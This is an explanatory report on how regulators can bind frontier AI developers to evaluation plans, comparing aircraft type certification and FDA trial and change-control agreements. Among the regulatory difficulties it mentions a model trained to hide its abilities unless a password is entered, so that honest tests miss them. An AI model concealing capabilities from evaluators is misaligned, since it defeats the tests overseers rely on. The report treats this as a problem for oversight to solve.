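# Binding evaluation plans and minimum requirements in frontier AI regulation

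## What an evaluation plan is and how a regulator can bind a developer to it

An evaluation plan is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer sets out, before testing a powerful model, which dangers it will test for, how it will run the tests, and which results would stop or restrict the model's release. A plan is binding when breaking it has a legal consequence, such as a fine or the loss of an approval. Lawmakers in several countries have begun to require such plans, or parts of them. They usually set a plan's minimum contents and let the developer choose the test methods.

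The models concerned are frontier AI systems, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, legislators have mostly decided which models a law covers by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10<sup>26</sup>. Computation is only a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, so Schuett and colleagues treat the threshold as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look.

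A regulator taking that closer look starts out knowing much less about the model than the company that built it. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, have unrestricted access to their own models, and know from experience which techniques bring out a particular model's abilities. By contrast, Schuett and colleagues note that the first nuclear power regulators knew more than industry did, because the US military had developed the technology. Governments may still have the advantage in at least one area of AI. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British government's testing from before February 2025, mentions that working out how a model could contribute to a real attack often takes highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. A state agency is more likely to have that information than a software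 company.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, used to judge a risk. It starts with a task set, the problems the model has to solve. For hacking, the AI Security Institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and the model succeeds if it finds it.

The harness is the software around the model during the test. It gives the model tools and memory, passes the outcome of each action back to it, and records its answers. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability. They can rewrite the prompts, train the model further on similar problems, bypass the safeguards that make it refuse, or allow it more attempts. Giving it better tools is also elicitation, so the two terms overlap.

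Testers underrate a model when they do too little elicitation. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit nearly as much from a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Testers can also overrate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. The standard remedy is to tune the prompts on a separate set of practice tasks.

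Evaluators then score the model's attempts. Flags are easy to score, because the model either found the text or did not. Open-ended questions need a marking scheme and a grader, who may be a human expert or another AI model. The score is used to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. One such threshold might be the ability to break into a company's network unaided. No test measures this directly, so somebody has to decide beforehand which score will count as reaching the threshold. The AI Security Institute described doing this for every threshold as a goal it was still working towards. The last part of the plan is the decision rule, which specifies what action to take based on the score.

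An invented plan for a single cyber risk puts the parts together. The developer, the tasks and the numbers are all fictional.

1. Risk: the model could break into the computer network of a mid-sized company without skilled human help.
2. Tasks: 40 capture-the-flag challenges on simulated company networks, which the developer has built itself.
3. Elicitation and harness: the model runs with its safeguards off, has a command line and a file for notes, and gets ten attempts at each task. Engineers first spend two weeks improving the prompts on separate practice tasks.
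4. Score and threshold: the score is the number of tasks the model solves at least once. A score of 20 or more counts as reaching the threshold.
5. Decision: at 20 or more, the developer holds the model back until an outside team has tried and failed to get past its safeguards. Below 20, it releases the model.

Much of the value of writing this down comes from doing it before the results are known. A developer that sees a score of 23 shortly before a launch will easily think of reasons why a limit of 20 was too strict.

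### Four ways to regulate

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. A regulator can tell firms which technology to use or which steps to follow. It can prescribe a result and leave the means to the firm, as with a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical. Or it can require the firm to plan by analysing its own hazards, deciding how to control them and writing the decisions down, within general criteria the regulator sets.

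US food safety law is an example of the third approach. Meat and poultry processors must identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and specify what they will do when a reading exceeds the limit. Regulators publish guides with examples, but each firm chooses its own limits. An evaluation plan has much the same structure, with the score of 20 as the limit.

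A fourth possibility is to require approval, so that nobody may sell or use the product until a regulator agrees. Coglianese and Lazer treat approval as an optional feature of a planning requirement, not a separate type of regulation; the food processors, for instance, need no advance approval of their plans. It still deserves separate treatment because a slow or understaffed regulator delays the product if approval is required, but not if the developer only has to plan.

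Applied to the invented plan, the four approaches come out as follows.

| Approach | What the law would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the method | Lines 2 and 3: the 40 tasks, the harness, the ten attempts | Dangers that the official tasks miss; what follows from a high score, unless the law adds a decision rule |
| Prescribing the result | No release, without strong safeguards, of a model that can break into a company network unaided | Which tests would show this, and how hard the developer must try to bring the ability out |
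| Requiring a plan | That the developer writes all five lines before testing and, in some versions, follows them | The content of each line, including the ten attempts and the score of 20 |
| Requiring approval | That the model stays unreleased until the regulator agrees | The standard the regulator applies, unless the law supplies one |

Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescribing results works where the government can measure them cheaply, and that prescribing methods works where firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. They see the strongest case for requiring plans in fields where neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is such a field, because its products are too varied, change too fast and go wrong for too many different reasons to suit fixed design standards or even uniform performance tests. They make an exception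 for narrow uses such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can undergo the same test as any other brake.

Their argument is about AI in general, from skin cancer detectors to chatbots, and not all of it applies to frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that frontier governance can focus on five to ten very large companies, and those companies build fairly similar products. Variety among firms is therefore a weak reason to prefer plans for frontier AI. The pace of change and the difficulty of measurement are better reasons. Directly testing whether a model can cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, so evaluators have to use substitute tasks and show that these are relevant.

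Coglianese and Lazer say that flexibility is useful only if the regulator can get firms to take the public goal seriously when they plan and then to carry out the plan. Otherwise, firms will probably not implement costly plans in ways that serve the public.

### Principles and rules

Whichever approach a legislature takes, it has to decide how specific the wording should be. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", to rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. For evaluations, the most abstract duty they consider would require companies to use adequate methods to test the properties of their systems. A more specific version would explicitly mention model evaluations, list the types of capability to test, and require companies to involve independent third parties and let the results inform the decision to release. The most specific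 would set out a detailed testing regime.

With rules, a company knows what it must do, and a regulator can check compliance cheaply. But rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking or outright gaming, for which Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but they give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce, because someone has to judge each case. For example, suppose a statute fixed the number of attempts in the invented plan at ten. If the next generation of models did much better with a hundred attempts, a developer could obey the statute exactly and still miss most of what its model could do.

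Schuett and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation duties abstract for now at every level, including voluntary technical standards. In 2024 they considered testing frontier models more art than science, and they thought companies were far better placed than governments to elicit abilities from their own models, partly because the best technique can differ between models. They expect the law to become more rule-based as good practice becomes established. They think precise rules already suit some duties, chiefly those on which categories of information a developer must report.

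Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. This could favour rules, because companies will interpret a vague duty to suit themselves, or principles, because companies will satisfy only the letter of a precise rule. They leave open which it favours, and recommend close oversight by regulators and third parties and a rapid build-up of expertise inside government. The recommendation depends heavily on that expertise, because without a competent overseer the developer decides what counts as "adequate" testing.

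### Content requirements and quality floors

A content requirement obliges the developer to address a given subject in its plan but doesn't set a standard for how well. A quality floor sets a minimum standard for a test or a result. For example, "The plan must describe how the developer elicits the model's abilities" is a content requirement, which a developer could meet by writing "one attempt per task, no tools". A quality floor might require "at least ten attempts per task, with safeguards off". The elements that Coglianese and Lazer list as typical of mandatory plans are mostly content requirements: identification of hazards, steps to reduce them, procedures for monitoring and correction, and staff training.

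A minimum requirement need not prescribe the method, because the developer remains free to do anything better. It can also be a principle rather than a precise rule. For example, a legislature could require developers to put at least as much effort into elicitation as a well-funded criminal group would, though the regulator would then have to argue about what such a group would do.

Minimum requirements for results achieve little when developers write their own tests, unless the tests must also meet some minimum requirements. Suppose the law required further safeguards before the release of any model that scores 20 or more out of 40. A developer could keep a model's score below 20 by making the tasks harder.

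### How a plan comes to bind

Suppose the developer in the invented plan runs three attempts at each task instead of ten, gets a score of 19, and wants to release the model. The consequences depend on the legal form of its commitment.

A regulator can make the plan a condition of approval. If it agreed to ten attempts and the developer submits evidence from only three, it can refuse. Aircraft certification works this way, and one proposal would extend the model to AI. Belfield sketches how approval might be introduced in stages. Companies would first have to notify the government of a large training run. Later, they would also submit a risk assessment before the run, including their plans for evaluations and testing. Eventually, they would need consent before training and again before release.

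The law may instead oblige a developer to follow its own published document. If the document specifies ten attempts at a test and the developer runs three, the developer is in breach and can be fined even if the model turns out to be harmless. But unless the law restricts amendments, the developer can change "ten" to "three" the week before the test. A law can also require a developer to write a plan without requiring it to follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer describe both arrangements in American law. Inspectors could check whether chemical facilities had followed their own accident-prevention plans, while a Massachusetts statute on toxic chemicals made firms write plans but did not make them comply.

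A licence applies to the company. If following the plan is one of its terms, a developer that departs from the plan risks losing its permission to operate. That is a heavier penalty, and perhaps one that a regulator would hesitate to impose over seven missing attempts. Belfield suggests a related measure, which would allow only companies that submit to oversight to accumulate the large stocks of advanced chips that frontier training needs.

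The weakest form is a presumption of compliance. In the EU, a firm that follows a standard from an officially appointed standards body is presumed to comply with the law behind the standard, as Schuett and colleagues explain. If the ten attempts came from such a standard, running only three would not in itself break the law, but the developer would lose the presumption and have to persuade the regulator in some other way that its testing was good enough.

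### Three questions for every regime

Any such regime raises three questions. The first is what makes the plan binding. In the example, this means asking what happens to a developer that runs three attempts after promising ten. The second is whether the minimum requirements guarantee that elicitation is done well or only that the plan mentions it. The third is whether plans built on different internal tools produce comparable evidence, meaning that two developers' results would support the same conclusion about two equally dangerous models.

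Scores can easily fail to be comparable when plans specify different numbers of attempts per task. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving any of the 40 tasks on a single attempt, and attempts are independent, it will solve about 8 with one attempt per task. With three, its chance of solving a given task at least once is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 49%, and its expected score is between 19 and 20. With ten, the chance is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%, and the expected score is about 36. A developer whose plan specified one attempt would therefore release this model, while one whose plan specified ten would hold it back, even though both had followed their plans.

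## A proposal to certify AI models as aircraft are certified

In the United States, a new type of airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees that its design meets a list of safety requirements. The FAA calls this process type certification and has used it for decades. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how a regulator could certify frontier AI models in much the same way. Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, took the two central documents of his scheme from the FAA.

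### The certification basis and the certification plan

The FAA is responsible for the certification basis, the list of requirements that a particular aircraft has to meet. Most of the list comes from published law. *Designation of applicable regulations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the applicant to show that the aircraft meets the rules in force on the date of the application and any extra conditions the FAA prescribes.

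The applicant is responsible for the project-specific certification plan, which sets out the tests, schedules and procedures for showing that the aircraft meets each requirement. Salvador quotes the standard for such a plan from *Type Certification* (2023), the FAA's internal order on the process: FAA staff should be able to conclude from the plan that carrying it out successfully would show compliance with the whole certification basis. The applicant therefore proposes how to demonstrate compliance with requirements that the regulator has set.

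The FAA can withhold the certificate from an applicant that skips a planned test. A missed milestone may also delay the final certification, according to the FAA's *ePSCP guide*, a template for these plans that the agency wrote with industry associations.

### One requirement, from rule to finding

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a two-engine airplane to have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 percent, or 12 feet of height for every 1,000 feet forward, once it is 400 feet above the takeoff surface. An airliner with both engines running climbs far more steeply, but the rule is demanding because it assumes that an engine has failed during takeoff. A companion rule for the last part of the takeoff explicitly requires the same 1.2 percent with the critical engine, the one whose loss does the most harm, not working.

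The applicant must then plan how to show this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer must show compliance with the companion rule at each weight, altitude and outside temperature. Nobody can fly every combination, so the FAA also accepts calculations that are based on flight tests and equally accurate. The plan would typically list flights at selected weights and altitudes with one engine idling or shut down, and describe the calculation that extends their results to all other conditions.

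After the tests, the applicant submits the data with an argument that they meet the requirement. The FAA checks both and makes a "finding" of compliance. It may send its own pilots to fly the aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airplane at full weight achieves 1.4 percent at a cool airport at sea level but only 1.1 percent at a hot airport in the mountains. The applicant can't average the two results, so it has to set a lower maximum takeoff weight for hot, high airports and put that limit in the flight manual.

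As a safety margin, *Takeoff flight path*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the manufacturer to subtract 0.8 percentage points from a two-engine airplane's actual climb gradient. The result is the "net" flight path, which airlines use to check that they will clear obstacles. An airplane that barely achieves 1.2 percent is therefore assumed to climb at 0.4 percent, or 4 feet for every 1,000 feet it travels forward.

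Two manufacturers may use different instruments and software to test their aircraft, and their results will still be comparable, because a climb gradient is defined the same way for every aircraft and the law sets the conditions under which a measurement counts toward certification.

### Special conditions and advisory circulars

If the published standards are inadequate for an aircraft because of a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA prescribes special conditions under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). *What is a special condition?* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a special condition as a regulation that applies to one aircraft design. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft in the world, had 32 of them, on matters such as the stairways between its decks and its behaviour in a crash.

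Each FAA advisory circular describes a method the agency will accept for showing compliance with a particular rule, such as the rule on floor markings that lead passengers to the exits. An applicant can follow the circular and expect few objections, or it can propose another method and persuade the FAA that it is as good. For the invented cyber plan, a circular might recommend ten attempts per task and a particular harness. A developer with a better harness could still use it, but a developer that wanted to run only three attempts would have to justify the smaller number.

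### Five phases for an AI model

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy. It would oversee models whose developers plan to exceed the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which no existing model had passed when he wrote. His process has five phases separated by four gates, and a developer above the threshold would need the regulator's consent to pass each gate.

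| Phase | What happens | Gate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses its plans informally with the regulator | A report of planned computation; projects below the threshold leave the process |
| Before training | A board of officials and independent experts examines the application to train | Training authorization |
| Training | The regulator monitors the run, while the two sides write the certification basis and the certification plan | The regulator verifies both documents and receives the finished model |
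| Compliance showing and finding | The developer runs the tests and argues from the results; the regulator checks the arguments and repeats a sample of the tests | Permission to release the model, with conditions on its use and instructions for continued safety |
| Post-deployment | Periodic tests, incident reports and inspections | None, but the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate |

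The proposal puts a gate before training mainly because a model could be stolen before release. A trained model is in effect a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model, so a rule that applied only at release could take effect after the theft. Training also takes months, which gives the two sides time to write the basis and the plan without delaying the developer.

An application for authority to train consists of the details of the model, a training timeline, predictions of the model's abilities, safety measures, and the security of the data centres. The predictions are the most original part of the scheme. During training, developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and can test them. Salvador would have the developer predict the model's scores at several checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each, and justify the predictions to the regulator.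 Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computation and data used in training, could supply part of the justification.

Suppose a developer predicts that its model will solve between 8 and 12 of the 40 cyber tasks halfway through training, but the model solves 17. The developer then has to revise its later predictions. If the revised predictions are for much greater abilities, it also has to strengthen its safety and security measures. In an extreme case, such as a model that matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training, the board could order a pause. This gives the developer a reason to predict honestly, because predicting too high means paying for unnecessary security and predicting too low risks a pause.

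These incentives do little to stop a developer from asking for a very wide range. Salvador would allow wide ranges for particularly novel models, where a surprise is most likely and a warning would be most useful. He also concedes that methods built on scaling laws may not reveal abilities that appear suddenly. A developer could also bring a surprising score back within its range by putting less effort into elicitation, because Salvador requires elicitation at checkpoints but doesn't set a standard for it.

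### Writing an AI requirement to the aviation standard

Salvador says the requirements in a certification basis should be demonstrable, meaning that each has, or soon will have, a test that rarely fails models that meet it and rarely passes models that don't. They should also be as specific and quantitative as possible, and together they should be comprehensive, so that a model that meets them all is ready for release. He does not write such a list himself, and says a sufficient one would probably be longer than his report.

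One of his examples comes close to meeting the first two demands. If a model proved able during training to browse the internet unaided, the regulator could add a special condition requiring it to obey robots.txt files, in which website owners list the pages that automated programs should not open. A tester could build several hundred websites with such files and count how often the model opened a forbidden page.

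Requirements for severe risks are much harder to write. The risk in the invented plan is that a model could break into a company's network unaided. A requirement for it in the FAA's style might read: "With its safeguards off and ten attempts at each task, the model must solve fewer than 20 of the regulator's 40 simulated network challenges." This is specific, and any competent team could run the test. But nobody knows how often a model that scores below 20 could still break into a real company's network, so nobody can say whether the requirement is demonstrable.

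To find out how reliably a test catches dangerous models, the regulator would need a collection of models it already knew to be dangerous. For 95 percent confidence that the test catches at least 95 percent of dangerous models, it would need at least 59 such models, even if the test caught every one, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 5 percent. A handful of companies build frontier models, and they do not release dozens of independent ones a year, let alone dozens known to be dangerous.

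The climb requirement avoids this problem because a test flight measures climb directly. The FAA also knows the range of weights, altitudes and temperatures that matter, and can forbid flights outside it. An AI regulator has no comparable list of prompts and tools, and attackers choose them after release. It could add a margin, as the FAA does with its 0.8 points, by setting the limit at 10 tasks instead of 20. But it would be guessing at the size of the margin, since there is no long record of how far real attacks outperform tests.

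The requirement could instead forbid the ability itself, but no test measures that directly. For abstract requirements like this one, Salvador resorts to structured argument, in which the developer divides a claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. He expects the first certification bases to rely more on principles than on precise rules. Two developers could then win approval with evidence that nobody can compare.

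Comprehensive requirements are also hard to write, as he acknowledges. The usual method is to list every way a model could cause harm and write a requirement for each. Regulators have little experience of harm from frontier AI, so they may miss whole categories. They may also assume that future accidents will be no worse than past ones. Several safeguards that each pass a separate test may still fail together.

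### The difficulties Salvador lists

Salvador asks whether another kind of regulation might work better, and also lists twelve difficulties. He grades them "shallow" if he thinks they are easy to solve, "deep" if approval cannot succeed without much more work on them, and "blurry" if it is too early to tell.

| Difficulty | Grade | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model in secret | Shallow | Few data centres are big enough, and cloud companies can check who their customers are |
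| Too many firms to oversee | Shallow | The cost of training keeps the number down |
| Burdens on small firms | Shallow | Subsidies and extra help from the regulator |
| False test results | Blurry | Officials observe some tests and repeat others without saying in advance which |
| Neglect of agreed safety measures | Blurry | Inspections, fines and closer scrutiny of the next application |
| Putting numbers on risks | Blurry | Precise numbers may not be necessary if developers reduce risk as far as is practicable |
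| Shortage of expert staff | Blurry | Few projects run at once, outside experts can help, and developers can do much of the work |
| Releasing or using an uncertified model | Deep | Technical checks on the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Writing a complete list of requirements | Deep | Early work on the list, and research into better methods |
| Showing that a model meets each requirement | Deep | Research into evaluations |
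| A computation threshold that goes out of date | Deep | A threshold the regulator can move, or several thresholds with different duties |
| Delay that costs the US its lead | Deep | Planning during training, and faster reviews as experience grows |

Two of the five deep difficulties concern the gap between requirements and tests, and his answer to both is essentially more research. On the compute threshold, he cites projections by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model with the abilities that required 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024 would fall from more than $150 million that year to about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A regulator would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to keep catching dangerous models.

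Salvador answers the concern about delay partly by citing the Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But 11 months is still long for AI, since by his own account developers release a new generation of models every one to two years and no lead lasts longer than a year. Software tests are much quicker to run than clinical trials, however, so drug reviews may be a poor guide for either side of the argument.

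Internal use is perhaps the hardest thing to police. A developer could copy a model straight after a supervised training run and let its own engineers use it without a certificate. It could also submit one model for certification and release another, or train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password, so that even honest tests would miss them. Salvador puts much of his hope in employees who report such behaviour, and notes that a Volkswagen employee revealed the company's emissions cheating in 2015.

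He also considers alternatives to approval. He thinks liability law would work poorly because victims would find it hard to prove negligence and the largest harms would bankrupt the company responsible. Private regulators licensed by the state would have too few customers to form a real market, and developers would have to trust these small firms with valuable secrets. Rules that covered only a model's applications would not address theft of the model or its use inside the company.

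### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Salvador supports using aviation as a model by citing the safety record of American commercial flights, on which he counts two deaths between 2010 and 2024. His count ended before the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. It also leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, a type the FAA had certified in 2017, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

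Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the new model's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the plane handled. The software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

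When Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA, the system was meant for rare manoeuvres at high speed and acted only when two separate signals were present. In 2016, about a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed one of the two signals and allowed it to move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. FAA test pilots and flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators that they did not.

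The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. It found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted, and that separate groups in the FAA had received only fragments of information about it. Each group could therefore work through its part of the certification without seeing how the system as a whole had changed.

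Delegation made this worse, because the FAA lets manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf and passed much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing staff. A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee quoted Boeing minutes from 2013 noting that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's staff proposed to present it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and a colleague whose job was to represent the FAA's interests agreed. Special conditions depend on somebody recognising that a feature is new, and the Boeing staff best placed to do so had an incentive to avoid calling MCAS new.

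The certification basis was also negotiable. Salvador notes that in 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement on crew alerts. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. About a tenth of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input, and update it as the design changes. The FAA must approve each employee who does delegated work. It must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features. Congress still allowed delegation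 because the FAA could not do all the work alone.

The MCAS case makes parts of the AI scheme look riskier. Late changes are routine in AI, where a developer can retrain a model in days. Salvador requires a developer that alters its model during certification to repeat a large sample of the tests. But a developer that retrains its model after release to fix a safety problem need only notify the regulator. The model generally stays in use, and the number of tests to repeat depends on how significant the change is, which is the judgement that went wrong with MCAS.

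He suggests dealing with the shortage of experts by passing much of the routine work to applicants and obtaining automated tests from the more trusted developers, so that only senior officials would need rare technical skills. This is also a concern, because the FAA's certification service, with more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff, lost track of one software system under a similar division of labour. A new AI agency would have far fewer staff and would be certifying products that are less well understood.

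Salvador believes that AI companies would behave better than Boeing did because they would need another approval within a year or two. They would want to stay on good terms with the regulator, but a company in a hurry for its next approval also has a reason to play down anything that might delay it. Boeing appears to have done this, judging by the 2013 minutes.

### Approval proposals since 2024

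Approval had prominent supporters when Salvador was writing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had both endorsed licensing in testimony to the US Senate in 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a framework that would have made licences conditional on testing before release. The only federal measures in force were the reporting duties in the 2023 executive order.

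Much of that support has since disappeared. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require testing by the Department of Energy, one of several such bills now before Congress.

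By October 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required developers to obtain approval before releasing a frontier model. The American states that have legislated mostly require developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and the EU relies on duties that a code of practice spells out. China comes closest to such a requirement, since providers must complete a filing before they offer a chatbot to the public.

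Salvador said a government could start with a weaker version of his scheme, in which officials would decide whether to approve a model based on the developer's own records, without checking them. He thought even this might lead companies to test more, since better records would make approval quicker or more certain. However, the 737 MAX case makes it hard to put much trust in unchecked records.

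## Agreed trial protocols and approved change plans for medical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also agrees on test plans with companies in advance, much as the FAA agrees on certification plans with aircraft makers. Through the FDA's Special Protocol Assessment, the agency and a drug company can agree on the design of a trial before it starts. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA approves predetermined change control plans, which set out how the maker may alter the device once it is on sale. These change plans address the question of who decides whether an altered product needs a new review, a problem the 737 MAX exposed.

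### Agreeing a trial before it starts

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to run large trials to show that the drug works. If the FDA decides afterwards that a trial measured the wrong thing, the company may have wasted several years. Congress created the Special Protocol Assessment process in 1997, and *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) is the FDA's guidance on it.

The process is voluntary and open only to trials that haven't begun. The company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, normally meets the agency first to discuss the drug's development. It then submits a complete protocol for a single trial, with specific questions for the agency. The sponsor has to justify the dose, the choice of patients, the comparison group and the endpoint, which is the measurement that decides whether the drug worked. It also explains how it will prevent bias, for example by assigning patients to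 treatments at random, and how it will analyse the results, including how it will handle missing data and any early looks at the results.

The FDA aims to complete 90 percent of its protocol reviews within 45 days, though it can take longer if it consults outside experts. If the sponsor sends unrequested revisions during the review, the agency ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn and starts a new 45-day period for the revised version. When the review ends, the agency sends a letter stating what it agrees and disagrees with. A sponsor that does not get an agreement can still run the trial and use the results to apply for approval.

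### Whom the agreement binds

The agreement mainly binds the agency. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change its position only if the sponsor consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division decides that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since then. Examples in the FDA guidance include new data that cast doubt on the endpoint, a safety problem with similar drugs, and a change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease. The agency can also withdraw if the sponsor left out relevant facts or misstated them. The director must offer the sponsor a meeting and document the scientific issue there. Between 1997 and 2016, the FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements and rescinded less than 1 percent of them.

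An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because it covers only the critical features of one trial's design. The agency can still find that the drug is unsafe or that the application as a whole is too weak.

The sponsor has no duty to follow the agreed protocol. If it changes the endpoint without asking, the agency is no longer bound by the agreement and judges the results like those of any other trial. The agency may rescind the agreement, but it may also still approve the drug. Under the same rule, an AI developer that ran three attempts per task after agreeing to ten would lose the regulator's promise to accept the test as adequate, but it would pay no fine. Losing that promise is serious for a drug company, which cannot sell the drug without approval, but would matter very little to an AI developer that needs no approval.

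### The agreement that Amarin lost

In 2012 the FDA approved Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug made by Amarin, for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people taking statins who had moderately high triglycerides and a high risk of heart disease. Under a Special Protocol Assessment agreement, it ran ANCHOR, a 12-week trial in 702 of these patients with the change in triglycerides as the endpoint. The trial succeeded, and the higher dose lowered triglycerides by about 21.5 percent compared with a placebo.

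Doctors hope that lowering triglycerides in these patients will prevent heart attacks. By 2013, three large trials of other drugs that alter blood fats had failed to show that adding the drugs to statins prevented heart attacks and strokes. That October, the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to two that ANCHOR did not justify approving the wider use, and the agency rescinded the agreement two weeks later. Amarin appealed within the agency and lost. In April 2015 the FDA declined to approve the wider use.

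Amarin had meanwhile started REDUCE-IT, a trial of more than 8,000 patients that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events directly. In 2018 Amarin reported a 25 percent reduction in the risk of such events, although some researchers thought the mineral oil in the placebo had exaggerated the benefit. The FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in December 2019.

Amarin's trial achieved the result its plan called for, but the plan still failed because the agency stopped believing that the endpoint was a good proxy for heart attack risk. Capture-the-flag scores are similarly a proxy for real attacks. A drug regulator can resolve such a doubt by waiting for a trial that counts heart attacks, but an AI regulator can't wait for one that counts break-ins at real companies.

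AI regulators would probably also need the exception for new science far more often than the FDA does. Testers regularly find that better tools or more attempts reveal abilities that earlier tests missed, and each such finding could count as a substantial scientific issue. A regulator bound by the FDA's terms would have to either rescind agreements often or accept results from tests it knew were outdated.

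### The parts of a change plan

US law normally requires a device maker to make a new submission to the FDA before introducing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with each new batch of data, that could mean a submission for every update. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in December 2022, a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get an inadequate device onto the market by promising to improve it.

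The statute is less than a page long and leaves the contents of the plan mostly to the FDA. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that plans for devices that use AI have three parts.

The description of modifications lists every planned change. The FDA wants each plan to contain only a few changes, all specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from additional cameras, and tuning the software for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The maker also has to specify how often it expects to update the device, whether updates install automatically, and whether every device will get the same update.

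The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers data handling, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates, and it links each planned change to a specific test with a pass mark fixed in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests and other measures will control the risks.

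The FDA reviews the plan in the same application as the device and must be satisfied with the device and each planned change. Its authorisation letter identifies the plan by title and version number. If problems with the plan remain, the agency can authorise the device without it. The maker generally needs a new submission to alter the plan later, so it cannot lower its own pass mark shortly before a test, as an AI developer might with a framework it has merely published.

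Most of the FDA's recommendations are content requirements. For instance, the agency asks for the acceptance criteria and the clinical considerations behind them, but it doesn't publish a number that every device must reach. A device's quality floor is set when the agency approves a plan containing specific numbers. Two similar devices may therefore have different floors, but neither maker can change its own floor alone.

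### Retraining an image classifier

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original's. A plan with the same design, using invented numbers, works for software that classifies photographs of skin lesions.

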